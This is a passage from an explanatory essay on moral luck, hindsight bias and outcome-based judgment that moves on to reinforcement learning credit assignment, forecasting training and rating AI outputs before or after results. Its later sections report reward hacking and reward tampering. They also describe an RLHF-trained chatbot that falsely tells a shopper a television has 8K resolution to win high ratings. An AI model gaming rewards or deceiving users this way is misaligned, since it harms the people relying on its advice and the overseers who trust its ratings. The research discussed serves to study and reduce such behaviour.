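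One can also hold that the death changes what Sally owes. She owes the child's parents an apology and whatever compensation is possible, while John owes them nothing. Williams's other example supports separating what people owe from how much they are to blame. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel worse than a bystander does, and we would think it strange if he didn't. If a blameless driver can have something to make up for, Sally can have more to make up for than John without being more to blame. Zimmerman makes the related point that Sally is to blame for more things than John is, since she is to blame for a death, but not to a greater degree.

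Kneer and Machery doubted that most people see a difference in blame. In one of their stories, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the telephone, and returns to find him drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

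| Question | Effect of the result when people read one story (*d*) | Share who rated both women the same when they read both |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 89% |
| How blameworthy is she? | 0.39 | 87% |
| How permissible was it? | 0.26 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 64% |

The pattern was much the same in a story about two toymakers who use a new paint without testing it for lead. When people compared the two, 83 per cent blamed them equally, but only 55 per cent thought they deserved the same punishment.

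To find out why results matter to people who read only one story, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people about the risk. Those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for Beth, and agreed more strongly that she should have realised an accident was likely. They did not think Anna knew or believed anything that Beth did not. Statistically, the difference in probability estimates accounted for nearly all the difference in perceived negligence, which partly accounted for the difference in how wrong people thought the act was.

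So people seem to judge Anna more harshly largely because they think, in hindsight, that the accident was more likely. But participants answered the moral question before the probability questions, and some may have raised their estimates to fit a judgment they had already made.

These findings count against the claim that nearly everyone sees a difference in blame. They do not rule out a difference, since the majority could be mistaken, and people may react differently to a stranger in a story than to a neighbour whose child has drowned.

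The findings also help explain the heart-surgery replication, where most people said that results should count. Those participants had read about one patient and one decision. Kneer and Machery instead asked in the abstract about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind and whose results differ only by chance, and more than 80 per cent of participants said that both were equally to blame. Perhaps people treat results as evidence about a decision only when they do not know everything else about it.

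### When a result is evidence

An outcome can reasonably influence how someone judges a decision if they do not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, but they thought outcomes should make no difference in their experiments because they had told participants everything relevant.

Suppose a hospital has 100 surgeons, half of whom decide carefully and half carelessly. Careful surgeons' decisions succeed 80 per cent of the time and careless ones' succeed 60 per cent of the time. The board learns that one surgeon's decision has failed, and knows nothing else about her. By Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in light of new evidence,

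Pr(careless | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

One failure raises the probability that the surgeon was careless from 1/2 to 2/3. If each surgeon makes one decision, we can expect 30 failures, 20 by careless surgeons and 10 by careful ones. A success lowers the probability to about 43 per cent, because careless surgeons account for 30 of the 70 expected successes. The board learns more from a failure than from a success here because failures are rarer.

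A board that dismissed everyone whose decision failed would still do badly, because it would dismiss 10 careful surgeons and keep 30 careless ones. It would learn more from a longer record, if each surgeon's habits stay the same and her results are independent. Each failure then doubles the odds that she is careless, and each success cuts them by a quarter. The probability that she is careless is about 74 per cent after four failures in ten decisions, and about 29 per cent after two.

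Now suppose the board can read the surgeon's notes, which record what the scans showed and how she weighed the risks. If the board concludes from the notes that there is only a 1 per cent chance she was careless, the failure raises that chance to about 2 per cent. If the notes leave no doubt about her evidence or her reasoning, the failure makes no difference, because the board already knows whether she was careless.

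The board also needs to be sure of its own probabilities. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, an ethics website, a doctor called Bob has to choose between two procedures. Option A always causes 10 minutes of pain. Option B has a 10% chance of causing 20 minutes of pain and otherwise causes none, for an average of two minutes. Bob chooses B, and his patient suffers the 20 minutes. According to the essay, Bob chose well, provided that his probabilities were roughly accurate. If they were not, the bad result may be a reason to revise them.

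How much to revise the probabilities depends on how sure one was of them. Suppose someone reviewing Bob's choice is 90 per cent confident that B causes pain one time in ten, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it does so six times in ten. She initially expects B to cause an average of three minutes of pain. After one bad result, the average rises to six minutes, so Bob should still choose B next time. After two, it reaches ten minutes, and the two procedures are equally good choices. If she had been certain of the one-in-ten figure, no number of bad results would have changed her estimate.

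Bob's first choice may still have been right by an evidence-relative standard, because he did not have those results when he made it. The results are evidence against the choice only if they suggest that he misread the evidence he had.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

The same uncertainty can justify some judgments that psychologists classify as hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), Hedden describes a juror who hears evidence about a dangerous stretch of railway and has to decide how probable a derailment was, given what people knew at the time. She gives a higher probability if she knows that a train did derail. Most psychologists would call this irrational, but Hedden argues that it is generally rationally permissible and sometimes rationally required.

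He gives two reasons. First, the juror may not have heard all the evidence that was available beforehand, and the derailment is a clue to what she missed. Second, the derailment bears on what the available evidence supported. Even a juror who has assessed that evidence correctly should not be certain that she has, and if she made a mistake and the train derailed, her estimate of the risk was more likely too low than too high.

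For example, suppose she thinks it equally likely that the evidence made a derailment 10 per cent probable and that it made it 30 per cent probable. Her estimate is therefore 20 per cent. A derailment is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so when she learns of one, she should become 75 per cent confident of the higher figure. Her new estimate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

In general, if her average estimate is *m*, with variance *v* (a measure of her uncertainty), her estimate should rise to *m* + *v*/*m*. Here that is 0.2 + 0.01/0.2, or 0.25. If she has no doubt about what the evidence supported, *v* is 0 and her estimate should not change. This holds if she trusts the evidence, meaning, for example, that she expects events to happen about 30 per cent of the time when the evidence makes them 30 per cent probable.

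This lets us ask how much uncertainty would justify the shifts that psychologists observe. A rise from 50 to 61 per cent, as in the later experiment, would be reasonable for someone whose uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. That is a lot of uncertainty, but not absurd for someone reading a page about an unfamiliar war. Some of Fischhoff's participants had heard false reports of the result, but they could still have responded reasonably to them.

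An online essay, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, applies a similar argument to a person's earlier opinions. If you trust your judgment but are unsure how strongly you expected something, learning that it happened should raise your estimate of how strongly you expected it. A commenter objected that your earlier opinion is a fixed quantity, which later events cannot change. That is true, but you can be unsure of a fixed quantity, such as how many times you have visited Paris, and learn more about it later.

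Hedden's argument shows that some shift is reasonable, but not that people shift by the right amount. It also doesn't justify a shift by people who already know the probabilities. Baron and Hershey's students read that a fair wheel would pay out 80 per cent of the time, so they didn't have to work out what the evidence supported, yet they still thought less of the man who lost. The only defence left is that they may not have believed what they read. Baron and Hershey admit this possibility, but reply that the students would still be biased unless they had good reason for their disbelief.

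### Praise and blame as incentives

The essay about Bob gives another reason to judge decisions by their prospects. Telling Bob that he chose well or badly can't change what he did, but it influences what he does next time. Future patients will be better off on average if he chooses B again, so we should praise him for choosing it, even though this patient suffered. Moore took a similar view of blame, and the essay quotes Sidgwick, who thought that utilitarians should consider how useful it is to praise a quality rather than how useful the quality is.

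Suppose instead that Bob's colleagues blame him whenever a patient suffers more than option A would have made them suffer. He can then expect to be blamed one in ten times when he chooses B, and never when he chooses A. If he wants to avoid blame, he will choose A, and his patients will suffer for ten minutes each instead of an average of two.

But judging by results does not always discourage good decisions. If Bob's colleagues blamed him in proportion to the pain his patients suffered, he could expect a fifth as much blame for choosing B as for choosing A, so he would still have reason to choose B. Judging by results is more likely to discourage good decisions when people ignore good luck and punish bad luck, or when the person choosing fears a severe penalty so much that he avoids even a small risk of it.

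Sometimes it is better to take results into account. Suppose two drivers run a red light and one of them hits a child. The essay gives two reasons to penalize that driver more, although the simplest version of the incentive argument would penalize both equally to discourage people from running red lights. First, the driver who hit the child is more likely to have been reckless in other ways, just as the careless surgeons were more likely to fail. Second, if the penalty depends only on running the light, a driver who has decided to run it has no further incentive to look out for children. An additional penalty for hitting someone gives him a reason to look, even if nobody can later prove whether he did.

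The incentive argument favours judging a decision by its prospects at the time if an overseer can see what the person knew and how they decided. Otherwise, penalties for bad results may be the only way to encourage precautions that nobody else sees.

The argument is about when to praise and blame, and an act isn't necessarily wrong just because punishing it would do good. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could and has never caused any misfortune. Punishing her as a scapegoat might do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has done something wrong. The essay's author concedes this and replies that he is interested in what does the most good, not in how to define "wrong". A defender of the actual-consequence standard can therefore praise Bob for choosing B, as the essay recommends, and still hold,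 as Moore would, that A was the right choice for this patient.

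## How reinforcement learning traces a late reward to earlier choices

Bob's colleagues can influence his later choices by praising or blaming him for earlier ones. Reinforcement learning (RL), a common way of training AI systems, uses feedback similarly. An algorithm adjusts a system's behaviour to raise the reward it receives, a number that usually depends on what happened rather than on what was likely to happen. After a single trial, this often encourages lucky gambles. Over many trials, the luck averages out, so RL tends to favour the choice with the best prospects.

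### Returns, values and advantages

RL treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some *state*, such as a position in a game. It takes an *action*, receives a reward, which may be zero, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give the standard definitions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less:

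return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the first reward, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its full amount, and one 500 steps away counts for under 0.01. If γ is 0.999, those fractions are about 0.90 and 0.61. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, but it also determines how much late results count. If each step were a year and γ were 0.99, a leak from buried waste 200 years from now would count for about 13 per cent as much as a leak today.

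The *value* of a state, V(x), is the average return from that state onwards if the system follows its policy. Q(x, a) is the average return if it first takes action *a* and follows its policy after that. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between them:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

An action with a positive advantage does better than the system usually does in that state. All three quantities are averages over everything that might happen next, so they are expected values like those in the drug case.

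There are two basic ways to estimate them. Monte Carlo methods wait until the end of each run and average the returns. *Temporal-difference* (TD) methods revise an estimate after every step:

V(x) ← V(x) + α × [r + γV(y) − V(x)]

The system has moved from state x to state y and received reward r, and α sets the size of the revision. Suppose the estimate for x is 60, the estimate for y is 70, and the move brings no reward. If γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the estimate for x rises to 61. A TD method can therefore give an action credit for improving the system's prospects before any result arrives. But if the estimate for y was wrong, the estimate for x now includes part of that error.

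### The drug case as a repeated choice

Suppose a system prescribes drug A, B or C to each of a long series of patients. For each patient, B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and the other is poison. (If the same drug cured everyone, the system could identify it after a few deaths.) The reward is the actual result, which is 90 for A, 100 for the cure and 0 for the poison.

With a single patient, drug B does better than drug A half the time. But over 100 trials, B's mean reward will probably be near 50. One result of B has a standard deviation of 50, so the mean of 100 results has a standard error of 50/√100, or 5. Drug A's reward of 90 is eight standard errors above 50, so B's mean has almost no chance of exceeding it.

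Many algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a list of averages. After each run, a *policy gradient* method makes the actions taken more likely in proportion to how far the return exceeded a baseline, which is usually the value of the state. If it fell short, they become less likely. Suppose the system starts by choosing each drug a third of the time. Its average return is then about 63, the same as careless Jill's when she reached under the cloth. According to *Skill or Luck?* (2024), one can use the advantage to split a return into a part that the agent caused and a part outside its control:

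| Result | Return | Average before the choice | Skill (the drug's advantage) | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-cures the patient | 90 | 63.3 | +26.7 | 0 |
| B cures the patient | 100 | 63.3 | −13.3 | +50 |
| B kills the patient | 0 | 63.3 | −13.3 | −50 |

The algorithm uses only the return and the baseline, so its update after a single run does not separate skill from luck. A successful gamble on B beats the baseline by 36.7, which is more than A ever does, so that one update reinforces B more strongly than a sensible prescription reinforces A. A fatal gamble falls short by 63.3. In effect, each update has an outcome bias, but the bias disappears in the long run. Successes and deaths are equally common, so the luck cancels and B falls short of the baseline by an average of 13.3 per trial.

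The result depends on what the system can observe. In Mason's version of the case, blood type determines which drug is the cure. If the system's input includes blood type, each type is a separate state with its own averages, and training will favour the cure for each patient. If the input omits it, training will favour A. So RL optimises for something close to the evidence-relative standard, with the system's input as the evidence. But the probabilities are just the frequencies in the training cases, so the policy may no longer pick the best prospect if later patients are different.

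Hájek's objection about unperformed acts does not apply here, because the algorithm finds that A is better than B on average by comparing patients who received A with other patients who received B. This comparison does not require any fact about what would have happened to a patient who received B if he had received A instead.

Averaging is essential, though. Some methods instead train a system to imitate past runs that had high returns. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling task on which these methods fail even with infinite data. The best of the task's three actions always gives a reward of 1, and the other two give random rewards. In the drug case, every run that scored 100 used B or C, so a system that imitated only those runs would risk every patient's life.

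### Where averaging fails

The rewards have to be accurate. Suppose the clinic records a patient as cured unless he complains within a month. Patients who die would be recorded as cured because they can't complain, so B and C would both average 100. More data would only make this mistaken result look more certain.

Rare disasters are a problem even when the rewards are accurate. Suppose a fourth drug cures every patient, but one time in a thousand it starts an epidemic worth −50,000. Its expected value is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 50,000, or about 50. But there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 trials will include no epidemic, and the drug will then have a perfect record and look better than A. It would take about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an epidemic. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that when rare events matter, simple averaging can require an infeasible number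 of samples.

The system's own choices also determine which results it gets. Suppose a drug cures 95 per cent of patients and kills the rest, but the first patient to receive it dies. A system that always picks the drug with the highest average result so far will never prescribe it again. Early good luck does less lasting damage, because the system keeps prescribing a drug that did well by luck and its average soon falls. Designers therefore make systems explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look inferior.

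A choice that occurs only once doesn't provide multiple outcomes to average. A neural network will still estimate the value of a state it has never encountered, based on similar states, but the similarity may be superficial. No number of ordinary coin tosses would give a system experience of the doomsday device, and if the coin landed heads, nobody would survive to record the reward.

A result that arrives after training has ended has no effect on that training. If a result arrives during training but long after the choice that caused it, the algorithm still has to link it to that choice.

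### Tracing a reward back to its cause

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the only reward comes at the end. The simplest TD method changes only the last state's estimate on the first run, the last two on the second run, and so on. The first state's estimate does not change until the hundredth run, and then only by a tiny amount, because each step passes back only a fraction of the change. A Monte Carlo method connects the reward to the first action on the first run, but the return it uses also depends on chance in the other 99 steps.

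*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates a TD method needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. Its method moves the reward closer to the actions that earned it. A neural network trained on complete runs predicts the return at each step, and the change in the prediction becomes that step's reward. If the predictions are 40, 40, 85 and 90, the four steps receive 40, 0, 45 and 5. The total is still 90, so the best policy stays the same. Ideally, no action would affect expected rewards after its own, so the algorithm could compare actions in a state by their average immediate rewards.

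"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" uses the example of repairing watches for sale. You know what a watch will sell for, but whether a brand is worth repairing also depends on the cost of the repair and the later delivery. Delivery costs vary with the weather. If you can learn from past deliveries how much the weather adds, you can subtract that amount and need far fewer sales to find out which brands are profitable. The paper's method, RUDDER, learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also raised scores on Atari video games, most clearly on those where rewards come late.

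Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and asks how relevant each action was to it. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure relevance by a ratio, which Bayes's rule lets one write in two ways:

Pr(action | result) / Pr(action) = Pr(result | action) / Pr(result)

If a third of all patients received B but half of the cured ones did, the ratio for B and a cure is 1.5. A leaflet given to a third of all patients and a third of the cured ones has a ratio of 1, so a cure gives it no credit. The ratio can also be used to calculate B's expected value. When the system picks drugs at random, a third of patients are cured, so B's expected value is 1/3 × 1.5 × 100 = 50. Looking back from results therefore gives the same answer as looking forward, if the probabilities are accurate. Unlike many TD methods, this one does not assume that recent actions deserve more of the credit.

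Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate skill from luck within a single run. In their example, Alice is learning football. She plays badly, but her team wins because Megan, a teammate she had never met, is excellent. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Before the game, Alice had no reason to think a win was more likely than a loss, so the baseline is 0. A policy gradient method would then make everything she did more likely, including her mistakes. After the game, she knows how good Megan is. With Megan, the team nearly always wins, so the baseline should be close to 1, and Alice's play should get almost no credit.

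A baseline like this may use information that only became available later, but the information must not depend on what Alice did. If Megan scored from Alice's brilliant pass, counting the goal in the baseline would take away credit that Alice deserves. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the information meets this condition, the update is still correct on average and the baseline leaves no more noise than the usual one. The estimates of what other actions would have achieved in that particular game serve only to reduce noise, and averaged over many games they give the ordinary expected values.

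*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) shows how delay can lead a system to choose a chance reward over one it could reliably earn by acting correctly. In its test, an early choice leads to one of two branches. On the first, the system receives a reward of 1 if the last of 100 actions is correct. On the second, a coin toss near the start gives the same reward half the time, whatever the system does. A system that acts correctly gets twice as much reward on average from the first branch, but methods that could not carry credit across the delay learned to choose the second. Hindsight credit assignment also failed, because the two branches end with the same observation.

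### One reward for a long answer

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and RL can treat each token as an action. When developers train a model on mathematics, they often give it only one reward, at the end, based on whether the final answer is correct. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that an answer to a school-level problem takes about 500 tokens, while one to a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. An *agent*, a model that acts over many turns using tools such as web browsers, may produce several hundred thousand tokens before it receives its single reward. In one set of programming tasks, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

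In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm from DeepSeek, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one answer in eight is correct, every token in it receives 1 − 1/8, or +0.875, and every token in the other seven receives −0.125. The group average replaces V(x) as the baseline, so developers do not need to train a second network to estimate values.

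GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If an agent makes one fatal mistake on its third turn and then does everything right, GRPO penalises the sensible later turns as heavily as the mistake. Over enough runs this evens out, because the mistake occurs more often in failed runs than the sensible turns do. Zhang considers this good enough for many single answers, but thinks the useful signal becomes too weak in long agent runs. He cites work in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves.

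Researchers have therefore tried to give each step its own credit. One method, VinePPO, has the model finish a partial answer several times and uses the average reward as the value of that partial answer. If two of eight continuations from just before a step succeed, and six of eight from just after it do, the step appears to have raised the chance of success from 25 to 75 per cent. This judges the step by the chance of success it leaves, although that chance is estimated from actual results. VinePPO did better than the standard methods it was compared with on two sets of mathematics problems, but each estimate requires many extra continuations.

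Two papers adapt hindsight credit to language-model agents. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the model's reasoning to judge which steps mattered. Compared with GRPO, it raised success rates from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. *GraphHCA* (2026) pools runs the model has already produced and estimates how often each state leads to success. It also improved on GRPO in both environments, without training a separate network.

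These are substantial gains, but the tasks are short and easy to repeat. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ALFWorld run lasts at most 50 steps and a WebShop run at most 15, and the model attempts each task eight times. We can learn little from these results about work whose effects take months to appear and that nobody can restart from the same point.

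When a task cannot be repeated, more records may not help. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a log of what an agent saw, did and achieved whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a doctor gives drug D to half her patients and drug E to the others, choosing by a symptom that she never writes down, and everyone recovers. Perhaps D would have cured all of them and E only those who received it, or perhaps the reverse. The records would be the same in both cases, however many patients she treated. A doctor cannot return a patient to the exact situation before a choice, but developers can do this in a simulator. They can then run both options many times and compare the average results to measure what the choice contributed.

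### Forecasts scored when events resolve

Forecasting avoids part of this problem because a forecast normally has no effect on the event it predicts. A doctor who prescribes B does not find out what A would have done. But once we know whether a predicted event happened, we can score every forecast the model might have made, just as we can say what a bet on Morgenbesser's coin would have paid. The remaining difficulties are luck and delay.

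The usual reward is the negative *Brier score*, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening:

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |

The overconfident forecast earns a higher reward nine times out of ten, but the honest one has the better average. No other forecast would average more than −0.09, so in the long run training with this reward pushes a model toward reporting the actual probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property and will probably make models overconfident.

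Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The first 10,000 questions came from the site and another 100,000 were computer-generated. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in these results measures how far stated probabilities differ from the frequencies of events, and lower is better in both columns:

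| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. So training on results worked, though the market remained well ahead.

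It worked poorly with the standard form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A version trained that way put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent, often at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 per cent. Suppose the group contains only the two forecasts in the first table. The division gives the better-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large or small the difference between them. The forecast of 100 per cent wins nine times out of ten, so training favours it, even though its one loss is larger than its nine wins combined.

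Dividing in this way makes training favour the option most likely to turn out best over the one with the best prospect. Under that rule, Kolodny and MacFarlane's driver would speed through the blind intersection, and training would favour neither drug A nor drug B in a direct comparison, since each does better for half the patients. Whether RL favours good prospects therefore depends on details of the algorithm as well as on the number of cases.

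A developer could also keep luck out of the reward by using probabilities as the target instead of results. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two approaches using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, the reward depended on how close the model came to the true answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random result, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with 40 per cent probability and 0 otherwise. A third condition rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, accuracy was about 0.75 with true answers, 0.65 with random results and 0.675 with format alone, so training on random results was apparently worse than giving no useful feedback.

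Levy then trained small models to match Polymarket prices, and they came much closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, did. This shows they learned to agree with the market, which is not quite the same as predicting events. When Levy tried training on actual outcomes, the models answered 50 per cent to every question. But the training used only 512 examples, which is few for such a noisy signal, and Levy had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a later note, Levy regrets keeping that division and says it weakens the findings about training on outcomes.

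Experiments with more data have been more encouraging. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions without fixed answer choices and found that adding a bonus for correct answers to a Brier-type reward worked better than using the Brier reward alone. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 news events, using a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. On 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a related model about seven times its size scored 0.211.

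The events in that experiment took a few days to several weeks to resolve, and all had resolved before training began. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening their system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day and stored the models' searches and forecasts. The following evening it looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, three small models became more accurate and better calibrated.

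Even with a one-day delay, the system found no available answer to an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions. Some sources were slow to publish, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions and left longer delays to future work. Discarding them risks a bias, because the models receive no feedback on events that run late, which may differ from those that happen on time.

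A developer who wants to train on events that take longer to resolve could use old ones with known results, but the model may already have read about them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends testing models on questions that were still unresolved during training. For training, both the forecast date and the result must come after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. In October 2026, a model with a cutoff at the end of January 2026 could learn from forecasts that took eight months to resolve, but not from any that took ten years.

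## Approval given before or after the results are seen

A developer who cannot wait ten years for a result can ask someone to rate the system's actions today. An overseer gives *foresight approval* when she rates an action by how promising it looks, without seeing its results. An evaluator gives *hindsight feedback* after seeing the action's real or simulated results. In two papers from January 2025, researchers disagree about which kind of rating is safer to train on.

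### Rating an answer on the spot

Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three steps. First, people pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

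The reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. If R₁ and R₂ measure how good two answers seem to a person, the usual assumption is

Pr(prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

where β measures how sharply the person tells good answers from bad ones. If β is 1 and the first answer is better by 2, the person picks it 88 per cent of the time.

RLHF avoids the long wait for results because people can rate an answer as soon as they have read it. But they rate it before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how helpful it will be, and the answer can influence their guess. A shopper who has just been told that the cheapest television has everything she wants will be pleased with the advice whether or not it is true.

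### Approving actions and approving steps

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would make the moves its overseer would think best, so its play would be limited by the overseer's ability as well as its own.

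Christiano thought this drawback was often worth accepting, because mistakes would do less harm. If an overseer rates actions lazily, the agent will work lazily, but an agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against the person who gave it. He also hoped that developers could start with a simple agent and a human overseer, then improve both together.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. This is the same mistake as speeding through Kolodny and MacFarlane's blind intersection. Suppose instead that the overseer gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has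 an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed *process supervision*, which rates each step of a piece of work. For example, a pupil whose two mistakes cancel out would get full marks for the answer but not for the steps. Lightman and colleagues studied the method further in 2023.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that step ratings do not prevent reward hacking, where a system gets high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. Ordinary RL adds each step's rating to all the rewards that come later, so a system learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, by whatever means. Uesato and colleagues (2020) had proposed *decoupled approval* to reduce the incentive to tamper with rewards. Both teams aim to guide a system's planning by something other than its own later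 rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues think decoupled approval needs stronger assumptions than their method does.

### Showing the evaluator what happened

Liang and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, think RLHF goes wrong because it rewards a system for making its evaluators too optimistic. They define two ways to value a conversation after which the user will make a decision. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and U(s₁) the utility the user can expect in the first of them, given how she will act after the conversation. Then

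foresight value = U(s₁) × Pr_user(s₁) + U(s₂) × Pr_user(s₂) + …

hindsight value = U(s₁) × Pr_sim(s₁) + U(s₂) × Pr_sim(s₂) + …

Pr_user is the user's probability distribution after the conversation, and Pr_sim is that of a simulator that has not read the conversation. The values calculated from them are both expected values, despite the word "hindsight", and differ only in whose probabilities they use.

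In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and prefers the cheapest. Set A ($1,860) and Set C ($1,438) have 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but the catalogue does not give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that B had 8K, and she chose it. A chatbot trained on ratings given after raters saw simulated results recommended C.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase −1 if it lacks the required feature, and no purchase 0. If the purchase has the feature, its score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose one in five sets like B has 8K:

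| What the chatbot tells the shopper | What she buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K | B | 1 | −0.6 |
| The catalogue does not give B's resolution | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The false claim has the higher foresight value because the shopper believes she has found a bargain, but it has a much lower hindsight value because four times out of five she has bought the wrong television.

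This works only if the simulator ignores what the chatbot claims about the televisions. If it took the claim as true, the simulated shopper would always unpack an 8K set, and training would reward the false claim again. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot cannot earn more reward by misleading it. In this example, moderate errors would not change the ranking, since C has the higher hindsight value unless the simulator gives B more than about an 87 per cent chance of having 8K.

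In Liang and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a simulated user reads the advice and decides what to do. The simulator then produces a result, which the evaluator sees before rating the advice. They also prove that an evaluator who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as well as one who sees everything. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything beyond the next 50 steps can change the comparison between two options by less than 0.05, where a return can be as high as 10. The proof does not cover errors in the simulation.

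They tried RLHS on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A language model with 70 billion parameters acted as both customer and simulator. For a chatbot with 7 billion parameters in the shopping task, the results were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after a result from the large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
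| Rating after a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Using immediate ratings left customers delighted, though they would have been better off buying nothing. The small simulator was less accurate than the large one but provided most of the benefit.

### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a shopping study with ten scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw several products whose features were hidden. Half dealt with a chatbot trained by RLHF and half with one trained by RLHS. They could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. Immediately after deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which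 Liang and colleagues used to measure regret.

| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

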